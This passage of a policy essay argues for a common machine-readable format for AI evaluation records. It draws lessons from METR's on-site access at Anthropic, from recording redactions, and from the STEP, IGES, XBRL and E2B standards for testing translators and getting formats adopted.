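If the most useful evidence can't leave a company, it makes sense to bring evaluators to it. Anthropic calls its arrangement with METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The arrangement is bilateral because the two parties negotiate what METR may see and what it may later publish.

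The main strength of private conversation is that people can ask what a number means. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI help they now tried far more. A schema designer would not have thought to include a field for that. Evaluators can also change their questions when an answer surprises them, whereas a form's questions are fixed before anyone fills it in. A company may also be more open in private. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

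But the company also controls the terms. It could decline individual requests, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

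Repeating on-site reviews also takes a lot of work. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks on one question at one company is 27.5 person-weeks. If six authorities each wanted their own study of ten developers, the total would be 1,650 person-weeks, or more than 30 person-years. Sharing one study per developer would reduce that to 275 person-weeks. Authorities are much more likely to accept a shared study if every study records its access, evidence and gaps in the same way.

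On-site reviewers can also learn what information a common format should include. Brinsa describes the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees as one of the most useful dates in the assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The EU form includes the dates of a model's first release and its arrival on the EU market, but no date for internal use.

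### Recording what was withheld and why

METR already describes redactions fairly consistently, but in prose, so readers comparing its assessments have to collect the statements from separate documents.

| Assessment | Redactions | Did they matter to the conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context on an interim report | No |
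| Four developers, February to March 2026 | Varied | No, except where noted |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | None | No |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the most informative evidence | Yes |

The first row comes from a comment by Sato of METR, and the second from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The third comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which adds that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic didn't, but the option is worth recording because a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

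An absence of redactions doesn't mean that readers can see all the evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied an internal review, monitoring results and details of a staff survey in a document that it did not publish. A record of withheld information should therefore cover evidence that the reviewer saw but never quoted, as well as passages that somebody cut. One entry might look like this (the example is invented):

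```json
{
  "evidence": "analysis of what limits research speed",
  "status": "withheld",
  "withheld_from": ["public"],
  "seen_by": ["outside evaluator"],
  "category": "trade secret",
  "reason": "would show competitors which obstacles to remove",
  "decided_by": "Example Lab",
  "importance_to_conclusions": "high",
  "importance_judged_by": "outside evaluator",
  "review_date": "2027-11-05",
  "commitment": "digest_of_salt_and_full_text"
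}
```

The evaluator should fill in how important each gap is, because the developer has an interest in calling every gap minor. The evaluator can judge whether a redaction was necessary if it sees the text before and after redaction, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

With entries like this, a regulator could search all its assessments for conclusions that depend heavily on hidden evidence and ask for confidential access to that evidence first. It could also notice if one developer cited "trade secret" far more often than others. A developer might respond by pasting the same vague sentence into every `reason` field, which no validator would catch.

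METR found that it could not clearly explain some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A reason such as "would show competitors which obstacles to remove" reveals that such obstacles exist and that the company has identified them. In such cases, the evaluator can leave the description and reason blank and record only that something is missing, who decided to withhold it, and how much the conclusions depend on it.

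## Testing translators and getting a format adopted

After a developer agrees to share a record, the regulator still depends on the translators at both ends to preserve its meaning. STEP's developers found that checking each translator against the standard was not enough, and that companies might ignore a translator even when it worked.

### Why a valid file can still be misread

A full STEP conformance test checks more than whether a file follows the schema's rules. According to Kemmerer, the tester gives a pre-processor a design described in text and drawings, then checks that the file it writes has the same content. For a post-processor, the tester loads a known file and asks questions about the design that appears. These checks would catch the software that turns a one-centimetre cube into a two-centimetre one.

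A translator can pass a conformance test and still fail in use, because the test covers only what the standard covers. STEP doesn't cover the accuracy settings that can break a solid model, or differences in how engineers build their designs. Optional elements also cause problems, as they did in IGES. STEP therefore groups its requirements into conformance classes, and a translator must support everything in a class to conform to it. Evaluation records still have the same problem as IGES, because most of their settings are optional.

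An interoperability test sends a design from one system to another and compares what each holds. Its drawback is that every pair of systems needs its own test. For N systems, Kemmerer counts 2N conformance tests, one for each translator, and N<sup>2</sup> interoperability tests. Ten AI developers reporting to six recipients would need 16 conformance tests but 60 interoperability tests.

Systems that test only with each other can also drift from the standard. Suppose a developer wrongly writes 30 where the schema expects 0.3, and the regulator's programmer fixes this by dividing every score by 100. The two systems now work together, but when another developer correctly writes 0.3, the regulator's database shows 0.3% instead of 30%.

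It therefore makes sense to run conformance tests first. In the 1990s, design-software vendors tested their STEP translators with one another over the internet in a programme called STEPnet, and found 10,000 different structural errors in twelve rounds. Kemmerer estimates that catching them early saved up to $60 million, but gives no calculation. But conformance testing rarely paid for itself. Gallaher and colleagues concluded that somebody had to subsidise at least the development of the test system, because vendors would not spend much on it.

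### How STEP's testers exchange known designs

STEPnet merged with a similar German programme in 1999, according to the MBx Interoperability Forum's *Who we are*, and the combined group now runs two test rounds a year. For the round from March to September 2026, the CAx Interoperability Forum (2026) set ten test cases. One uses a model of a vise, which the organisers supply in the native formats of three design systems.

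A vendor exports the vise to STEP and runs NIST's file checker on it, since the organisers refuse files with basic syntax errors. The vendor also reports what other systems should find in the file, such as the number of tolerances and other manufacturing notes that apply to the whole assembly. Each vendor that imports the file then reports what arrived, including whether all, some or none of these notes are attached to the right parts. The counts can match even when half the notes are attached to the wrong part.

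Sometimes two vendors disagree because the standard is ambiguous. The MBx Interoperability Forum's *What we do* explains that participants then agree on an interpretation and publish it in a set of recommended practices, which later translators can follow.

Companies also need quicker checks for everyday exchanges. *Interoperability Requirements for CAD Data Transfer in the AutoSTEP Project* (Frechette, 1996) describes interviews with the car makers and suppliers in the AutoSTEP trial. The most common check was to look at the picture on the screen. Some companies also read their own exported file back in and compared it with the original, which they called a loop test. Others compared surface area, volume or mass in the sending and receiving systems, and most accepted a difference of 1%. A STEP file can carry some of the numbers for such checks, such as how many parts an assembly should contain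 (PTC, *About Exchanging Validation Properties*).

The companies' biggest problem was mismatched software versions, down to individual patches. Frechette also describes a design that went through two design systems and several conversions before a machine cut the part. The part came out wrong, and nobody could tell which conversion caused the error. Testers should therefore record the exact version of every translator and keep the file from each stage.

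### A round trip for an evaluation record

The same method would work for the hacking test from earlier.

1. The developer lists what the regulator should find: 40 exercises, 12 solved, ten attempts allowed at each, filters off and no temperature recorded.
2. The developer's pre-processor writes the neutral file, and a validator checks it.
3. The regulator's post-processor loads the file. The regulator then fills in the same list from its own database, without seeing the developer's answers.
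4. The regulator's pre-processor exports the record again.
5. A program compares the two files field by field.
6. Two readers, one at each end, look at the record in their own system and answer the same questions about what the result means.

The outcome might look like this:

| Fact | Developer's file | Regulator's database | Second file | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises solved | 12 | 12 | 12 | No fault |
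| Temperature | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | Comparing the files |
| Filters | Off, in an extension field | No column | Missing | Comparing the files |
| Attempts | 10 at each exercise | 10 runs of the test | 10 at each exercise | Asking the readers |

The last row shows why the readers are needed. The regulator's programmer misunderstood the field for attempts and stored its value in a column for repeated runs. The regulator's pre-processor reads the number from that column and writes it back to the attempts field, so the two mistakes cancel out and the files match. A loop test on a single system can miss mistakes in the same way.

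Asked how likely one attempt is to succeed, the regulator's reader would say 30%, thinking that this was the average of ten runs. The developer's reader would know that the model needed only one success in ten attempts. If all the exercises were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance *p* that one attempt succeeds would satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.3

which gives *p* ≈ 3.5%. The regulator would overestimate it more than eightfold, using a file that passed every automatic check.

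The readers should not have worked on the translators, because anyone who had would already know what each field was meant to contain. If the readers' answers differ, both should read the developer's original log. If they still disagree, the schema or the log is unclear, and rewriting the translator won't help. The readers should also say whether the score is comparable with an earlier one, because a regulator will make this kind of judgement from it.

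One clean record is a poor test of a translator, so the shared set of test records should include awkward cases, such as a metric without an upper limit, a test with cancelled exercises and a field the developer has withheld. *CAx-IF Overview* (Rosche, 2017) describes a similar shared set for STEP, which NIST had modelled in four major design systems and reviewed with expert users and vendors.

Most fields should match exactly. A 1% difference may be harmless in the volume of an engine part, but in a set of 10,000 transcripts it could mean that 100 are missing. Software could run the automatic steps for all 60 pairs after every update. The readers' time is more limited, so they could test only a few pairs each year, plus any field whose definition has changed.

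### Why design-software vendors agreed to IGES

Good tests make a format usable, but people still have to want to use it. At the Air Force meeting in 1979, vendors agreed to disclose their database structures even though they feared that this would give away their competitive advantage.

Kemmerer's account suggests that self-interest helped change their minds. The evening before the vendors' panel, one vendor's representative had been recruiting staff for an unannounced robotics company, which would need design data from other firms' systems. Large Navy contracts were also coming, and no vendor wanted to look unhelpful to customers.

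The project was cheap to start. The Air Force, the Navy and NASA were each willing to put in $25,000, and the National Bureau of Standards provided someone to chair it. The core team's members had worked with the vendors before, and neither of the two vendors who opened their databases thought that the team favoured the other. The founders put "Exchange" in the name to suggest that the specification would not dictate how vendors built their own databases.

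### What held STEP back

Getting STEP adopted was harder, although the car industry broadly agreed that a neutral format was the best solution. Brunnermeier and Martin asked industry executives why companies had done so little about it. One reason was that every company would benefit from the standard whether or not it helped pay for it. The car makers thought their large suppliers should invest more. The suppliers replied that they lacked the resources and that the car makers would benefit too.

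Vendors also faced technical risk, because STEP translators were difficult and expensive to write and a vendor could not be sure during development that its product would conform. Buyers doubted that the software would work well, and its value to them depended on whether their partners bought it too.

Rivalry between vendors made agreement harder. Brunnermeier and Martin note that a vendor might argue for a single design system across the industry, but only if it was the vendor's own. Developing standards was not the car companies' business, so they needed an expert whom no competitor would suspect of bias. The study proposed NIST for this role. The proposal suited NIST, which had commissioned the study, but NIST had already done the job reasonably well for IGES.

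Gallaher and colleagues add that vendors had commercial reasons not to support a neutral format, and that better technology would not remove them. A neutral format makes it easier for customers to switch to another product. Vendors also profited when suppliers had to buy several design systems to satisfy different car makers. Dassault, the French maker of CATIA, still had a strong reason to support STEP because its European customers demanded it.

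In the early 1980s, most car makers used design systems they had written themselves and were willing to put resources into STEP. By its first release, they had moved or were moving to commercial systems and could make their suppliers use the same ones, so their interest in STEP faded. The suppliers now needed STEP most, as Frechette also observed, but the car makers had the most influence over it.

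The companies Frechette describes saw only technical obstacles, and one participant predicted immediate acceptance if STEP worked. STEP translators improved a great deal in the following years, but the three big American car makers kept demanding native files.

Computer Graphics World's *Stepping Forward* (2000) reported that some vendors and users seemed to be cutting back on STEP because they expected new web services to exchange designs directly. The evidence was thin, since the magazine's editor gave no count of companies and had noticed only that speakers at an industry conference mentioned STEP less than at any time since 1994.

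The same article describes an exception, a division of the manufacturer TRW that required partners who did not use CATIA to send STEP files. About 95% of the division's translations ran automatically, but its automation manager said the policy took "enormous effort" to put in place. The companies that waited for the web would have waited a long time, and all the major design-software vendors have now deployed the latest edition of AP242, according to NIST. An AI developer that puts off a common schema because it expects language models to translate everything soon is making a similar bet, though with better evidence.

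### XBRL and E2B after regulators required them

A regulator can break this kind of deadlock by making a format compulsory. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules requiring company accounts to use XBRL, or eXtensible Business Reporting Language. Companies attach a standard tag to each figure, so that software can find "revenue" in any company's accounts. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), 43 of the 55 types of filing it reviewed now require some machine-readable data.

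The mandate produced the files, but many had errors. In early 2015, the co-founder of a company that analyses the filings said in Compliance Week's *Errors persist into 2014 year end XBRL filings* that the most common error was still the wrong scale, such as 325,000 instead of 325 million. Both are valid numbers, so a check on the type of value would accept either. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, lists wrong signs and wrong financial years among the other errors. A tag can also be valid but misleading. Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* describes a company that uses a general "expense" tag for share-based pay, which costs it no cash.

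Companies may create their own tags only if no suitable standard tag exists. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) reports that custom tags still made up 16 to 21% of the tags in annual reports between 2018 and 2020, depending on the type of company. Some of these were surely justified, but a program comparing two companies can't match tags that only one uses. The rate fell for most types of company in 2023 and again in 2024, so the problem was shrinking 14 years after the mandate.

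These mistakes also appeared when the EU introduced its own XBRL filings. The CFA Institute's *For the EU, Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021) found scaling errors and problems with custom tags, and noted that auditors had to check only the text that people read, not the tags behind it.

The data are useful despite the errors. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes a study of 5,000 annual reports in which AI made far fewer mistakes with XBRL than with plain text or web pages. Its overall error rate fell to 9.19%, still about one answer in eleven.

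Drug regulators in the EU, the United States and Japan require companies to report side effects in E2B, a format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers. A companion guideline defines what counts as a serious reaction, and companies describe reactions with terms from a shared medical dictionary. The current version of E2B also has separate codes for information that is unknown, was never asked for, or has been masked by the sender for privacy. An AI schema could copy these codes.

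E2B doesn't guarantee good data either. A company can send a valid report once it has an identifiable patient, someone who reported the case, a suspected drug and a reaction. The report may omit the dose, which a researcher might need to judge whether the drug was responsible. A low minimum is sensible for urgent warnings, but it means that the number of valid reports is a poor measure of how informative they are. Duplicates also remain a problem, because a doctor and a manufacturer may report the same patient separately.

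XBRL has to let companies add new tags, because a company's accounts may contain items that no other company has. E2B fixes its fields, and senders describe unusual details in a written account of the case. For AI evaluations, fixed fields with a written explanation are probably the better model, since a regulator needs every developer to use the same field for attempts or safeguards.

A regulator could also copy a change that the SEC began in 2018. Companies used to tag a separate copy of their readable report, but now they put the tags in the report itself. An AI developer could do the same with a system card, so that a figure on the page, such as 30%, was also the value that software read. Somebody would still have to check the tags, because the page could show 30% while the tag behind it contained 0.03.

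### Who gains, who pays and who could require a format

| Party | Main gain | Main cost | Power to require a format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Fewer separate forms | Pre-processors, and easier comparison with rivals | They could agree on one together |
| Outside evaluators | One format for all clients | Pre-processors | Little |
| Regulators | Records they can compare | Post-processors and a share of the schema's upkeep | Laws and official codes |
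| Downstream companies | An easier choice between models | Little | Contracts, if they are large customers |

XBRL has a similar imbalance. XBRL US (2026) summarises the SEC's findings as benefits for the people who use the data, with most of the costs falling on companies and the SEC itself. XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* (2026) lists gains for companies too: more active trading in their shares, cheaper capital and lower audit fees. Both organisations promote XBRL, so they have an interest in presenting it favourably.

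AI developers have less to gain at first. A developer that writes a pre-processor saves little work if only one authority accepts the result, and an authority has little reason to accept a format that no developer uses. A few regulators could solve this by promising to accept the same evaluation record for a fixed period, say five years, so that developers know their work would not be wasted.

The European Commission is in the best position to start, because its Model Documentation Form already has official standing. The Commission could publish a schema for the form and accept documentation in either version. Making the schema compulsory would be a bigger step, since signatories of the Code of Practice don't have to use even the existing form.

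Government buyers can also require a format when they purchase systems or services. Gallaher and colleagues report that the US Defense Department required STEP for design data on its contracts, and that NASA required its design systems to support STEP. A health ministry that buys an AI service could ask for evaluation records in a common format. It should ask only for what its staff will use. FedRAMP's trouble getting cloud companies to use OSCAL suggests starting with a short profile.

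A common AI format also needs a neutral organisation to run the tests and settle disputed definitions. An evaluator that depends on developers for access would be an awkward choice. NIST has the experience, but it doesn't expect to maintain its documentation templates after handing them over. Governments could pay a standards body to do this work, which would cost little compared with the time developers and regulators would otherwise spend on faulty records.

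### What developers could lose from easy comparison

Design-software vendors feared that customers would switch to a competitor. AI developers also worry that a common format would let anyone sort their safety results in a table, where the most careful developer might rank last.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each with a 3.5% chance of solving any hacking exercise in one attempt. One developer allows ten attempts per exercise and reports a 30% success rate, while the other allows one and reports 3.5%. In a sorted table, the first model looks more than eight times as dangerous, although the only difference is that its developer tested it more thoroughly. If regulators or journalists reacted to such tables, developers would have a reason to test less.

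The number of attempts should therefore be a required field, and software that ranks models should not compare records in which it differs. A regulator could also ask every developer to report the result for both one attempt and ten. This wouldn't remove all differences in effort, since one developer may have better agent software, but it would remove one of the easiest to exploit.

Developers may also hesitate to join a public test that exposes faults in their translators. To address this, STEP's testers signed a non-disclosure agreement that keeps detailed results and discussions of particular vendors inside the group. The MBx Interoperability Forum considers this confidentiality one of the main reasons for its success. The drawback is that buyers can't look up a particular product's faults, such as losing half the tolerances.

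An AI testing group could adopt the same rule for translator faults and publish a list of the versions that passed. The secrecy should not extend to safety results. A developer can fairly ask to fix a faulty post-processor in private, but that does not justify hiding how often its model broke into a network.
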